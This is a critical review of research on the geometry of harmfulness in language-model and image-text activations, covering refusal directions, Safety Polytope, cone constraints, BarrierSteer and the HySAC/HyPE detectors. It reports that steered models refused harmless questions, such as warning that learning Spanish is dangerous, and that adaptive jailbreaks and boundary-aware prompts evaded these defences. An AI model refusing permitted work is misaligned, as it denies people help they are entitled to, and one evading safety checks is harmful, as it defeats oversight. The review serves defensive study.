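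### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models refuse some requests for reasons other than harm, such as requests for their hidden instructions. Khindkar and Povarova compared these refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Gemma-2-9B. They fitted one boundary between harmful and neutral prompts and another between prompts about the model itself and neutral prompts. The direction perpendicular to the first boundary had a cosine of 0.68 with the usual difference in means between harmful and neutral prompts. The direction perpendicular to the second had a cosine of 0.24 with that difference in means and 0.25 with the first direction.

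These cosines don't support Khindkar and Povarova's description of the usual refusal direction as a mixture of category components. The harmful component alone accounts for 0.68², or 46%, of the direction's squared length. Adding the second component raises this to only about 47%, after allowing for the overlap between the two, so more than half of the squared length lies outside both.

The figure of 0.68 for the angle between the harmful component and the difference in means mostly reflects the choice of fitting method. It doesn't measure a split between categories, because both come from comparing harmful and neutral prompts. With only ten prompts per category, there is no reason to expect two methods to produce the same boundary.

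Khindkar and Povarova steered the model with the difference-in-means vector for harmful prompts while it was refusing questions about itself. The frequency of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random vectors of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, and its text remained coherent. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, it now said it couldn't provide information that might harm others.

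The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Adding a random vector gave 0.22. In a related experiment, strengthening features associated with harm made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, and in one case it warned that learning Spanish could be dangerous.

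Steering with a direction taken from the end of the prompt, just before the answer, can change the reason a model gives for refusing. This complicates Zhao and colleagues' account that this part of the prompt mainly encodes refusal. The steered model may treat a question about its instructions as harmful, or it may only use words associated with harm. Khindkar and Povarova counted words and refusals, so their results are direct evidence about refusal and its wording, but only indirect evidence about judgements of harm.

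### Linear interventions and unfamiliar jailbreaks

If harmfulness were one direction, an intervention that controls it on ordinary requests should also work on disguised ones (jailbreaks). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, found that two linear methods failed this test. Both train small edits to a model's activations so that it refuses harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, 6.0% and 2.5% of ordinary harmful requests got past the edited models, compared with an average of about 44% and 45% of jailbreaks. Results for Qwen-2.5-7B were similar.

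Yang and colleagues argue that the boundary between harmful and harmless activations is curved, so that no linear edit can remove harm cleanly. They support this with a theorem that, of all edits that make activations independent of the harm label, replacing every activation with the overall average distorts them least.

As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose half of all requests are harmful and an activation is (x, z), where x is 3 or −3 at random and z is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Replacing z with zero removes all information about harm and leaves x unchanged. The average squared distortion is 1, whereas replacing the whole activation with the average (0, 0) gives 9 + 1 = 10. The theorem fails whenever part of the activation is independent of harm and the edit can leave that part unchanged. Real activations may not divide so neatly, so this needs to be measured.

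The researchers also show a plot of layer 16 in which a curved boundary separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts. But the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to a few, so groups that overlap or curve around each other in it may still have a flat boundary between them in the full space.

Yang and colleagues' best defence trains the same linear edits on examples in which the model first names the harmful concepts in a request and then answers. This reduced jailbreak success in Llama-3.1-8B from about 44% to 22% with one method and from about 45% to 10% with the other. They believe the training concentrates harm into a linear part of the activations, but it may instead teach the model to examine a request before answering. In that case, the original failures came mainly from what the edits had learned rather than from the shape of harmfulness.

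They also judge a jailbreak's success by whether the model refuses, so a jailbreak could count as successful while the model still represents the request as harmful. A direct test of the curved boundary would use the full activations and compare flat and curved boundaries on jailbreaks that neither was fitted to.

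## Safe and unsafe regions fitted to language-model activations

If the boundary between safe and unsafe activations is curved or has several sides, as Yang and colleagues believe, measuring activations along a single direction will miss some harms. Researchers have fitted regions to activations instead, using polytopes, cones and neural networks. Defenses that use some of these regions stop most jailbreaks. The regions are much weaker as evidence about the shape of harmfulness, partly because one flat boundary often classifies activations nearly as well as many do.

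### How the Safety Polytope works

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024), an early version of the region account, describes jailbreaks as shifting activations outside a safety boundary, with the largest shifts in the low and middle layers. The paper leaves the region undefined and treats its boundary as impossible to measure directly. Its defence uses an automatic search to choose which layers to restrict and how strongly.

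Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, made the region explicit. Their method, the Safety Polytope, first passes the activation h through an encoder that computes 16,384 features:

f = ReLU(Ah + c).

Here A and c are learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Each facet k has a direction φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and an activation with features f counts as safe if φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every k. Suppose there are two features and two facets, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and thresholds of 2. An activation with features (3, 1) exceeds the first threshold by 1, so it counts as unsafe even though it meets the second condition.

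Training requires only examples labelled safe or unsafe. A safe example has to lie inside every facet by a margin κ, so its penalty is the sum over all facets of

max(0, κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ).

An unsafe example has to lie outside only one facet j, and its penalty is

max(0, κ − φⱼ·f + ξⱼ).

With κ = 0.5, a safe example with features (3, 1) would get a penalty of 1.5, all from the first facet. An unsafe example with the same features, assigned to that facet, would get no penalty because it is outside the safe region by more than the margin. Further terms keep the facet weights small and most of the features at zero.

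The method checks the activation before the model generates each token. If the activation is outside the polytope, the method searches for the nearest one that meets every condition, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. In practice, Chen and colleagues took 100 small steps to reduce a weighted sum of the distance and the violations. For Qwen2-1.5B, the sum also fell as the activation moved further inside the polytope. This term had a weight of 5,000, compared with 10 for violations, so the correction would tend to continue past the boundary.

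The argument for a convex region comes from a result about policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If two policies each keep expected harm below a limit, then choosing between them by coin toss does too, and the expected features of this mixture lie halfway between those of the two policies. This doesn't carry over to single activations, because the midpoint between the activations for two safe texts does not represent a random choice between those texts, and a model given that midpoint may produce something entirely different.

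### The polytope as a defence against jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues trained the polytope against jailbreaks by recording the activation at layer 20 for every token that a model wrote in response to attack prompts. They labeled every token in a harmful response as unsafe. They trained on the three attack methods that worked best against each model and tested on nine.

The safe and unsafe examples in these data both come from attacks and differ mainly in whether the model complied. The polytope may therefore separate refusing from complying rather than harmless from harmful. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that models represent these two distinctions differently.

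The table gives accuracy on held-out activations and attack success rates averaged over the nine methods. It also includes an ordinary neural classifier with about as many parameters, which Chen and colleagues used for steering in the same way.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, polytope | Attack success, neural classifier | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, neural classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
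| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 5.1% | 91.24% | 97.28% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 40.5% | 90.82% | 92.90% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 16.4% | 83.96% | 87.56% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, barely changed with the polytope. Attacks on the defended Qwen model succeeded 11.81% of the time on average across nine methods. Eight of the methods succeeded less than 1.5% of the time, while the ninth, which adapts its prompts to the defended model, succeeded every time.

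Part of the improvement on Ministral may come from damage to the model. Chen and colleagues report that the corrected model could write incoherent text under many of the attacks, and a judge of harmful content would count such text as safe.

Another experiment on Ministral shows that much harmless text lies outside the polytope. When the researchers replaced every flagged token with "Sorry" instead of steering its activation, the MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With steering, the score stayed at 63.3%, presumably because the corrections were too small to change the answers. The false alarms would make sense if the polytope detects compliance, because answering an exam question is more like complying with a request than refusing one.

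### Why the more accurate classifier defended less well

On Llama2-7B, the neural classifier was six points more accurate than the polytope but let through about 20 times as many attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good defence needs a good geometric model of the activations.

High accuracy does not guarantee good steering. Suppose complying with a harmful request adds (1, 1) to an activation, where the first coordinate drives the output and the second is a by-product. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is perfectly accurate. But correcting the activation until this classifier labels it safe changes (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the model still complies.

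But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because the two classifiers were also trained with different losses. The neural classifier was trained with cross-entropy, which pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.9999, a small change in the underlying score changes the probability by only about a ten-thousandth as much. If the correction followed the gradient of the probability, it would hardly move the activation.

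The detailed results suggest that something like this happened. Chen and colleagues also fitted polytopes directly to the activations, without the encoder. On Ministral, attack success with these polytopes was identical in all five training runs, to the precision reported, as if the correction never affected the output. The neural classifier's results were within about one point of these on four of the seven attacks that both experiments included. The classifier probably defended badly because its corrections did very little. If so, its results aren't evidence for or against the safe region being a polytope.

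The same problem makes the encoder's contribution hard to interpret. Over those seven attacks, adding the encoder reduced the average success rate on Ministral from 51.5% to 1.7%. On Qwen, the polytope's average was 0.4% without the encoder and 0.8% with it. A flat-sided region in the activations was therefore good enough for Qwen, and its failure on Ministral may have been due more to the correction than to the region's shape.

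### How many facets the data need

Chen and colleagues also trained polytopes on BeaverTails, whose labelled questions and answers are a more direct test of harmfulness. They report that average accuracy on Ministral across the dataset's 14 kinds of harm rose from 76.8% to 82.5% as the number of facets went from 1 to 40. This seems to favour a region with many facets.

However, the accuracies listed for each kind of harm average 82.9% with one facet and 83.6% with 40. The gain comes from two kinds where training a single facet barely worked, animal abuse (50%) and misinformation (56%). On the other 12, one facet averaged about 88% and 40 facets averaged 85%. Some of the listed figures may be wrong, because the final results for Llama 2 and Ministral, including the spread between runs, are identical for eight of the 14 kinds.

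When the researchers trained on all kinds of harm together, one facet was 80.2% accurate on Ministral, the full polytope 82.2% and a neural classifier 83.9%. The extra facets help a little, but a single flat boundary in the encoder's features is enough to detect most of what the polytope detects.

Many facets were also inactive, meaning that training examples rarely violated them. Chen and colleagues suspect that an inefficient loss is the cause. The rule for assigning unsafe examples to facets may also contribute. It first assigns each example to the facet it violates most, then randomly moves some examples to other facets they violate until the assignments are spread widely enough. For K facets, the target is an entropy of ½ log₂ K, which √K equally used facets would achieve, so about seven are enough when there are 50. The number of active facets therefore depends partly on this rule and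 isn't a count of the kinds of harm the model distinguishes.

The active facets responded to different topics. When the researchers masked words in texts about child abuse, one facet reacted most to bullying, another to sexual content and another to kidnapping. They trained the encoder and the facets together, though, so the encoder may have created some of this separation.

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* that far fewer constraints are enough when the encoder is instead a sparse autoencoder. This network represents each activation as a few active features and learns to reconstruct the activation from them. For each kind of harm, they grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and started one constraint from the centre of each cluster.

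In Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure ended with two constraints for 12 of the 14 kinds of harm, with accuracies of 95 to 99%. In the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, it ended with two for 10 of the 14, with some loss of accuracy. Accuracy on child abuse was 83.3%, compared with 93.1% for five constraints that started from random directions. Across all 14 kinds, the average was 86.8% with the autoencoder and 88.4% with the best random starts.

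These results leave open whether one constraint would be enough. Uehara and colleagues chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so this procedure couldn't select one constraint. Their separate search with random starts also began at two constraints. Its results did show that extra constraints can be redundant. For discrimination and violence, each unsafe example violated more constraints as the number of constraints grew, while accuracy stayed flat.

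### Cones and cylinders

A flat facet counts everything beyond it as unsafe. If unsafe activations instead spread out from a point in a narrow range of directions, a cone should fit them more tightly. (Unlike refusal cones, these surround unsafe activations.) Uehara and colleagues define a cone constraint by an axis φ of length 1, a tip a = ξφ and an angle α. Its score for the features f is

s = (f − a)·φ − ‖f − a‖ cos α.

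The activation f is unsafe when s > 0, which happens when the line from the tip a to f makes an angle smaller than α with the axis. For example, if the axis is (1, 0), ξ = 1 and f is (2, 2), then a is (1, 0) and f − a is (1, 2), which has length 2.24 and makes an angle of 63° with the axis. If α is 60°, the score is 1 − 1.12 = −0.12 and the point is safe. If α is 90°, the score is 1 and the point is unsafe.

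At 90°, the cosine is zero and the formula becomes s = φ·f − ξ, which is the condition for a flat facet. Half-spaces are therefore the widest cones.

In training, the cones tended to widen until they became half-spaces. Uehara and colleagues prevented this by training the axis first, then the angle and finally both together. Their most accurate setting still ended with an angle of 87° and reached 96.7% accuracy. Another setting, with an angle of 74°, reached 96.4%, so the width of the cone seems to matter very little.

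Uehara and colleagues then compared starting the constraints from clusters of sparse-autoencoder features with starting them from clusters of ordinary activations. Starting from autoencoder features gave more accurate cones for 12 of 13 kinds of harm but had no clear advantage for flat facets. They take this as a sign that cones capture the shape of unsafe clusters better than flat facets do.

The result shows only that cones are more sensitive than flat facets to where they start. When both shapes start from the autoencoder, cones have the higher listed accuracy for five kinds of harm, flat facets have the higher accuracy for another five, and the two tie on the remaining two. Their average accuracies differ by about 0.1 percentage points.

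In one model trained on all kinds of harm, cones reached an accuracy of 95.6%, compared with 94.0% for flat facets. The researchers attribute the flat facets' lower accuracy to having scaled the directions to length 1 for the cones but not for the flat facets. Their results with cylinders support this explanation. The cylinders require safe activations to stay at least a certain distance from an axis and between two limits along it. In training, 27 of the 36 distances shrank to zero, leaving only pairs of parallel flat boundaries in those cases. The cylinders also had directions of length 1, and they reached 95.0%.

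All these accuracies were measured on test examples from the same dataset as the training examples. On a moderation benchmark with Qwen2-1.5B, adding the flat polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. Uehara and colleagues did not test the cones on this benchmark or on jailbreaks.

### A safe region that is open in most directions

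A polytope with a few dozen facets can't enclose the harmless requests in the bounded region of activation space that the region account requires.

A bounded polytope in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 facets. A triangle has three sides, and a tetrahedron has four faces. With fewer than d facets, some direction v is perpendicular to all the φₖ, so moving from h to h + tv changes none of the scores, however large t is. With exactly d facets, either such a direction exists or some direction lowers every score at once, so the region is still unbounded.

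The polytope excludes known kinds of harm more than it describes normal activations. With 30 facets in a 4,096-dimensional activation space, at least 4,066 independent directions have no effect on the classification. A new kind of harm that differs from harmless text only along those directions would be classified as safe.

The smallest convex region around the safe examples would avoid this, but a standard algorithm for computing it takes time that grows roughly as the number of examples to the power d/2, where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that power is 2,048. A ball bounds the region in every direction using only a centre and a radius, and some image-text systems use one in hyperbolic space.

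The argument is more complicated for a polytope with an encoder, because ReLU features are never negative, which gives the region 16,384 additional boundaries. With two features, for instance, these boundaries and the single constraint f₁ + f₂ ≤ 2 enclose a triangle. A few dozen facets could therefore bound the safe set in feature space, although the training loss does not favor this.

A flat facet in feature space can also correspond to a bent or broken boundary in the activations. Suppose an activation is a single number x with features f₁ = ReLU(x) and f₂ = ReLU(−x), which add up to |x|. The constraint f₁ + f₂ ≤ 2 makes x safe when it is between −2 and 2, inclusive. The constraint −f₁ − f₂ ≤ −2 makes x safe only when it is at most −2 or at least 2. This second region is in two pieces, so it isn't convex.

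### Curved boundaries in BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, a method that replaces the facets with neural networks. Each network gives the activation a score b(h), and the activation counts as safe if every score is at least zero. The training loss again requires safe examples to score at least zero on every network and unsafe examples to score below zero on at least one.

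The correction comes from control theory, where engineers use similar scores to keep robots away from obstacles. BarrierSteer treats the change in the activation since the previous token as a movement u. When a score is too low, it finds the closest movement that satisfies

∇b·u + αb ≥ 0,

where ∇b points in the direction in which the score rises fastest and α sets the strength.

Suppose b = 1 − x and the activation moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The score b is now −1 and its gradient ∇b is (−1, 0). With α = 0.1, the x part of the movement can be at most −0.1, so BarrierSteer replaces the movement with a step of 0.1 in the opposite direction, which puts the activation at (−0.1, 0).

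Tran and colleagues trained on 320 harmful behaviours and tested on 80 others. Attacks on Ministral succeeded 51.19% of the time without a defence, 23.91% with the Safety Polytope and 0.83% with BarrierSteer. The polytope did much worse than in its original test, perhaps because that test could include behaviours from the training data. But Tran and colleagues developed BarrierSteer, a competing method, and their implementation of the polytope may differ from the original.

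BarrierSteer's success is further evidence that the earlier neural classifier failed for some reason other than its lack of flat sides. BarrierSteer's networks have about as many parameters in total as the polytope, but their training loss and correction are designed for steering. However, the steering strength α needs careful tuning. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 cut Ministral's score on school maths problems from 62.6% to 10.3% and raised its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions from 21% to 68%.

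Tran and colleagues tested the value of curved boundaries more directly in Qwen2-1.5B. They trained one network for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined all 14, then repeated the experiment with linear probes. Without a defence, a judge considered 22.77% of responses harmful. This fell to 0.86% with the networks and 2.89% with the linear probes, or about 10 and 32 harmful responses to 1,120 test prompts.

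These figures depend on how the researchers combined the scores. They used

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb₁₄)),

which approaches the lowest of the 14 scores as κ grows. In this experiment κ was only 0.01. If an activation is exactly on all 14 boundaries, every score is zero and B is −100 × ln 14, or about −264. The correction therefore treats a borderline activation as if it were far outside the safe region. With κ between 2 and 50, where B is closer to the lowest score, the networks' harmful rate was 7.6 to 9.0%. That is worse than the average of 4.74% from using just one of the networks.

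Another version enforces the 14 conditions separately and doesn't use κ. It gave harmful rates of 1.82% with the networks and 8.87% with the linear probes, so the advantage of nonlinear scores doesn't depend on the odd choice of κ.

The shape of the boundary may not explain the advantage. The networks are also much larger, with 5.9 million parameters each, compared with 1,537 for each linear probe. The researchers also set the strength α to 1 throughout. In their jailbreak experiments on the same model, this setting made the model refuse 77% of harmless questions and cut its MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8%. They reported only harmful rates for the 14 combined networks, so stronger disruption of the model could account for some of the difference.

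A test on Gemma-2-9B gives better evidence against relying on one fixed direction. Tran and colleagues used the networks only to decide when to intervene, then added the difference in means between safe and unsafe activations. Attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with this method, 12.5% when the fixed direction was ablated, 19.5% without a defence and 0% with BarrierSteer. They tried only one strength for the added vector, but the results suggest that the best correction depends on the activation.

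### Whether the boundary belongs to the model

Flat facets, cones and pairs of parallel boundaries all classify these data about equally well, but at most one of them can match a boundary the model uses. Steering doesn't show which one does, if any, because moving an activation far enough across any of them may change the output. BarrierSteer's mathematical guarantee doesn't show this either, because it applies only to the learned scores. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an activation with safe scores can still lead to harmful text.

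Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured how convex the region of activations is for each class a network predicts. They took two activations that the network assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points between them and ran each point through the remaining layers. Their measure of convexity is the share of points that the network also assigned to that class. They found that regions were approximately convex in networks for images, sound, text and other data, and that further training on a task generally made them more convex.

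This result always holds at the last layer because the network chooses the class with the highest linear score, and a class that scores highest at two points also scores highest everywhere between them. A convexity test for harmfulness would have to use earlier layers, where convexity isn't guaranteed.

Such a test could distinguish flat facets from cones if researchers fit both to the activations themselves. With flat facets, the midpoint between two safe activations is always safe, but it can be unsafe if the unsafe region is a cone. For example, a cone with its tip at (1, 0), an axis of (1, 0) and an angle of 45° excludes (3, 3) and (3, −3) but contains their midpoint, (3, 0). Researchers could look for pairs of real activations whose midpoints the two shapes classify differently, run those midpoints through the rest of the model and ask it Zhao and colleagues' question about whether the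 prompt could cause harm.

Researchers could also move activations across a fitted boundary in small steps and record where the model's answer changes. If it changes at the boundary for many requests, including ones from other datasets, the boundary probably reflects how the model behaves. If it changes elsewhere, the boundary only reflects how the classifier separates activations. Chen et al., Uehara et al. and Tran et al. measured accuracy and the harmfulness of outputs, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

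## Image-text models trained to place unsafe content in a hierarchy

HyPE, a detector of harmful prompts for image generators, uses a ball in hyperbolic space. The ball has an edge in every direction, so it avoids the main weakness of a polytope with a few dozen facets, which is open in some directions. HyPE depends on an earlier model, HySAC, whose developers trained it to place unsafe content farther from the origin than safe content. Both systems work well on data like their training data, but they are only weak evidence about the shape of harmfulness, because the hierarchy comes from how the developers trained HySAC.

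HySAC and HyPE build on CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. CLIP turns each image or caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to place an image's embedding close to its caption's. A search engine can then find images for a caption by looking for the nearest image embeddings. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so they all lie on a sphere (Chou and Alam, 2024, *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*). Distance from the origin therefore carries no information in ordinary CLIP.

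### Distance in the Lorentz model

The Lorentz model is a coordinate system for hyperbolic space. It gives each point a vector x of ordinary coordinates and one extra coordinate, x₀, which depends on them. If the curvature is −κ, then

x₀ = √(1/κ + ‖x‖²),

and the distance between two points is

d(x, y) = (1/√κ) arcosh(κ(x₀y₀ − x·y)).

At curvature −1, the origin has x = 0 and x₀ = 1. A point whose ordinary coordinates have length r is therefore at distance arcosh(√(1 + r²)) = arcsinh(r) from the origin. This distance is 0.88 for r = 1 and 1.82 for r = 3.

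The formula also shows why trees fit well in hyperbolic space. In a tree, the shortest path between two branches runs through the point where they meet. Similarly, when two points in different directions are far from the origin, the route through the origin is nearly as short as the direct one. For points in perpendicular directions, it is 22% longer at r = 3 (3.64 compared with arcosh(10) = 2.99) and only 7% longer at r = 100. At r = 0.1 it is 41% longer, the same as in flat space, so a model gains little from hyperbolic space unless its embeddings lie far enough from the origin.

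Researchers dispute whether this advantage matters in practice. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a two-dimensional hyperbolic embedding captured a hierarchy of English nouns better than a 200-dimensional flat one. Chou and Alam cite a later finding that flat embeddings become competitive once researchers remove an unnecessary limit on the vectors' length.

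### Entailment cones

An entailment cone is the region that holds everything more specific than a given item. (It is unrelated to the refusal cones and cone constraints of earlier sections.) The cone of an item x has its tip at x and opens away from the origin, with half-angle

ω(x) = arcsin(2K / (√κ‖x‖)).

HySAC sets K to 0.1. At curvature −1, the cone's half-angle is about 24° for an item of length 0.5 and 6° for one of length 2. General items, which lie near the origin, therefore have wider cones than specific items.

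To check whether y is in the cone of x, we extend the line from the origin through x and measure the angle φ between this extension and the line from x to y. If φ is no larger than the cone's half-angle ω(x), y is inside. When y should be inside, the training penalty is max(0, φ − ω(x)). For example, if φ is 30° and ω(x) is 24°, the penalty is 6°, or about 0.1 radians.

### How HySAC orders safe and unsafe content

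*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) introduces HySAC, a version of CLIP trained further on a dataset called ViSU. Each of ViSU's 165,000 entries contains a safe image, its caption, and unsafe versions of both. The unsafe versions cover 20 categories, including violence, nudity, theft and drug use.

The training aims to place safe captions closest to the origin, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and then unsafe images. A contrastive loss brings paired items closer to each other than to the other items in a batch. The pairs are an image and its caption, and a safe image and the unsafe caption from the same set. An entailment loss also trains each safe caption's cone to contain the matching safe image, that image's cone to contain the unsafe caption, and that caption's cone to contain the unsafe image.

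After training, the distances of the four groups from the origin formed four separate peaks, for both the training items and ViSU's test items. The training therefore ordered the groups as its developers intended, and the order carries over to new items from the same dataset.

HySAC's hierarchy also differs from the one in the hierarchy account, where harm contains violence and violence contains poisoning. HySAC puts all 20 categories of harm in the same outer layers, and none of its losses trains the model to place one kind of harm inside another, so its success could not show that harms form a tree.

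HySAC uses this ordering to redirect unsafe queries. It moves a query's embedding towards the origin until it reaches a distance calculated from the average distance of safe content. For example, shortening (0.36, 0.48) from length 0.6 to 0.5 gives (0.30, 0.40). This doesn't change the direction, so the query should keep its subject but lose what made it unsafe.

### Where the improvement in retrieval comes from

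Poppi and colleagues tested redirection by using unsafe captions to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images. A search succeeded only if the top result was the safe image from the caption's own set. HySAC succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP, an earlier model trained to forget unsafe concepts. The table gives the success rates for several models.

| Model | Unsafe caption to safe image | Unsafe image to safe caption | Safe caption to its image |
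|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 19.1% | 45.9% |
| Safe-CLIP in hyperbolic space | 5.1% | 9.8% | 46.9% |
| HySAC | 30.5% | 42.1% | 49.8% |
| HySAC without the safety-entailment loss | 1.4% | 7.4% | 51.0% |
| HySAC in flat space | 2.1% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

The safety-entailment loss puts unsafe captions inside the cones of safe images. Without it, success with unsafe captions fell to 1.4%, below ordinary CLIP's rate. Safe-CLIP also did slightly worse after the researchers moved it to hyperbolic space, so using hyperbolic space alone does not improve redirection.

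The flat version of HySAC probably failed to train, so its poor results may not show that hyperbolic space is necessary. It was worse than ordinary CLIP at matching safe captions to their images, although the other models trained on ViSU were all much better than CLIP at this. With unsafe images as queries, it ranked the right caption among its top ten only 0.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for CLIP.

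The failure has at least two possible explanations. Poppi and colleagues kept the settings they had used for HySAC, although flat space uses a different cone formula, arcsin(K/‖x‖). With K = 0.1, an item of length 0.5 has a half-angle of 12° instead of 24°. The supplement's formula for φ in flat space also swaps the general and the specific item. For a general item at (1, 0) and a specific one at (2, 0), φ should be 0°, but the printed formula gives 180°. If the code has the same mistake, training pushed the flat model towards the reverse order.

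Chou and Alam designed a flat model more carefully, adjusting K and using squared distances. It reached 35.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 33.8% for MERU, the first hyperbolic version of CLIP, with similar training. In both models, the entailment loss also moved captions towards the origin and images away from it. Flat space can evidently represent this kind of ordering, so a flat HySAC with properly tuned settings might work too.

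A comparison with the direction account is also missing. A simple steering baseline would compute the average difference between the embeddings of unsafe and safe captions in ordinary CLIP or Safe-CLIP, then subtract it from each unsafe query. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of HySAC's lead comes from its geometry and how much from applying any correction at all.

Tests on real photographs gave smaller gains. Poppi and colleagues used unsafe captions to search pools of 1,000 unsafe and 10,000 safe images. HySAC returned a safe image 96.2%, 93.9% or 80.1% of the time, depending on which of three sources the unsafe images came from. Choosing at random would return a safe image 91% of the time. The researchers could not measure whether the images HySAC returned were relevant.

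### Detecting unsafe images by their distance

HySAC can also serve as a simple classifier that flags an image if its embedding's distance from the origin exceeds a threshold. It flagged 99.5% of 1,000 nude images. On a mixed set of 237 safe and 205 unsafe images, it wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe images and missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones.

The first result uses a threshold of 0.52, which gives a false alarm rate of 43.7% on the mixed set. The second uses 0.53. Detection of nude images falls to 89.2% at that threshold and to 59.6% at 0.54. A classifier this sensitive to small changes in its threshold would be hard to deploy on images from a new source.

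The actual false alarm rate may also be higher than the listed 16.5%. Poppi and colleagues list an accuracy of 78.9% on the mixed set, but error rates of 16.5% and 6.8% would put the accuracy between 83.5% and 93.2%. The false alarm rate they list at the lowest threshold is 53.6%, exactly the share of the mixed set that is safe, so they may have divided the errors by all 442 images. If so, the 16.5% rate means that the classifier flagged about 73 of the 237 safe images, or 31%.

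By the same measures, a classifier made by adding one layer to ordinary CLIP had a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 11.0%. If that layer is linear, as the description suggests, classifying by a single direction in CLIP's embeddings produced fewer errors than classifying by HySAC's radius.

### HyPE's ball

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, use HySAC's text encoder without changing it. Their detector, HyPE, draws a ball around the origin and flags every prompt outside it. It thus combines a region with a hierarchy, and its only trained parameter is the radius R. HyPE chooses R to minimise

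½R² + (1/(nν)) × [the sum of max(0, dᵢ − R) over n harmless prompts],

where dᵢ is the distance of prompt i from the origin and ν is a setting. The first term shrinks the ball and the second penalises harmless prompts left outside. Increasing R slightly raises the first term at a rate of R and lowers the second at a rate equal to the share of prompts outside divided by ν. At the minimum these rates are equal, so the share outside is νR. The researchers set ν to 0.0325. If R were 0.6, about 2% of the harmless training prompts would be outside. Fitting HyPE therefore amounts to picking a percentile of the distances that HySAC's training had already produced.

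The ball can also be described by a direction. At curvature −1, a point lies within distance R of the origin exactly when x₀ ≤ cosh R, which for R = 0.88 means x₀ ≤ 1.41. This boundary is flat in Lorentz coordinates, so a linear probe with a weight of 1 on x₀ and 0 on every other coordinate would classify points the same way. The squared coordinate in the first section's example turned a ball into a half-space in the same way.

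HyPE's precision, recall and F1 were all 0.98 on ViSU's test prompts. It was 99% accurate on 30,000 harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. But it detected only 66% of 340 harmful prompts from another collection, I2P, and classified the rest as safe.

False alarms also rise on less familiar text. When a test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the false alarm rate is recall × (1 − precision)/precision. This gives 2% for ViSU, but when the researchers translated the ViSU prompts, the rate was 33% in Spanish, 29% in French and 24% in Italian. On SneakyPrompt, where an AI model had rewritten each harmful prompt as a similar harmless one, HyPE's precision of 0.68 and recall of 0.93 give a rate of 44%. The region account predicts this weakness for harmless but unusual prompts.

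Maljkovic and colleagues also tested attackers who know the boundary and tune their prompts to stay inside it. Detection became much weaker, but these prompts tended to lose some of their harmful meaning.

### Whether HyPE learned from harmless prompts alone

Maljkovic and colleagues describe HyPE as trained only on harmless prompts, on the premise that harmful ones will show up as outliers. The radius was trained this way, but other parts of the system relied on harmful data. HySAC's encoder had already been trained to push the unsafe half of ViSU outwards, and the researchers chose ν by the F1 score on validation data that included harmful prompts.

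HyPE's results don't show that a model of normal prompts is enough to catch unknown harms. The encoder determines which prompts fall outside the ball, and nothing in its training pushes out kinds of harm that are missing from ViSU. One could test this by training the encoder without examples of theft, for instance, and checking whether prompts about theft still fall outside the ball.

The comparison with flat space has similar problems. A ball fitted to ordinary CLIP embeddings had an F1 of 0.66 on ViSU, far below HyPE's. But CLIP had no safety training, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of such training. The listed precision of 0.08 must also be a mistake, because with a recall of 0.96 it would give an F1 of 0.15. A precision of about 0.5 would match the reported F1, and would mean the flat detector flagged nearly everything.

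### Is unsafe content a special case of safe content?

HySAC's order assumes that unsafe content is more specific than safe content. Poppi and colleagues say that ViSU's unsafe items are specific cases or modified versions of the safe ones, but only the specific cases fit this assumption. In one pair, the safe caption describes a tiled bathroom with a toilet and sink, and the unsafe caption adds blood and a mother beating her child. The unsafe scene is still a bathroom with a toilet and sink, so the safe caption mostly applies to it too. In a pair from another of HyPE's test sets, the safe prompt has an older woman giving her husband a present, and the harmful prompt replaces the present with a sexual act, so neither prompt is a specific case of the other.

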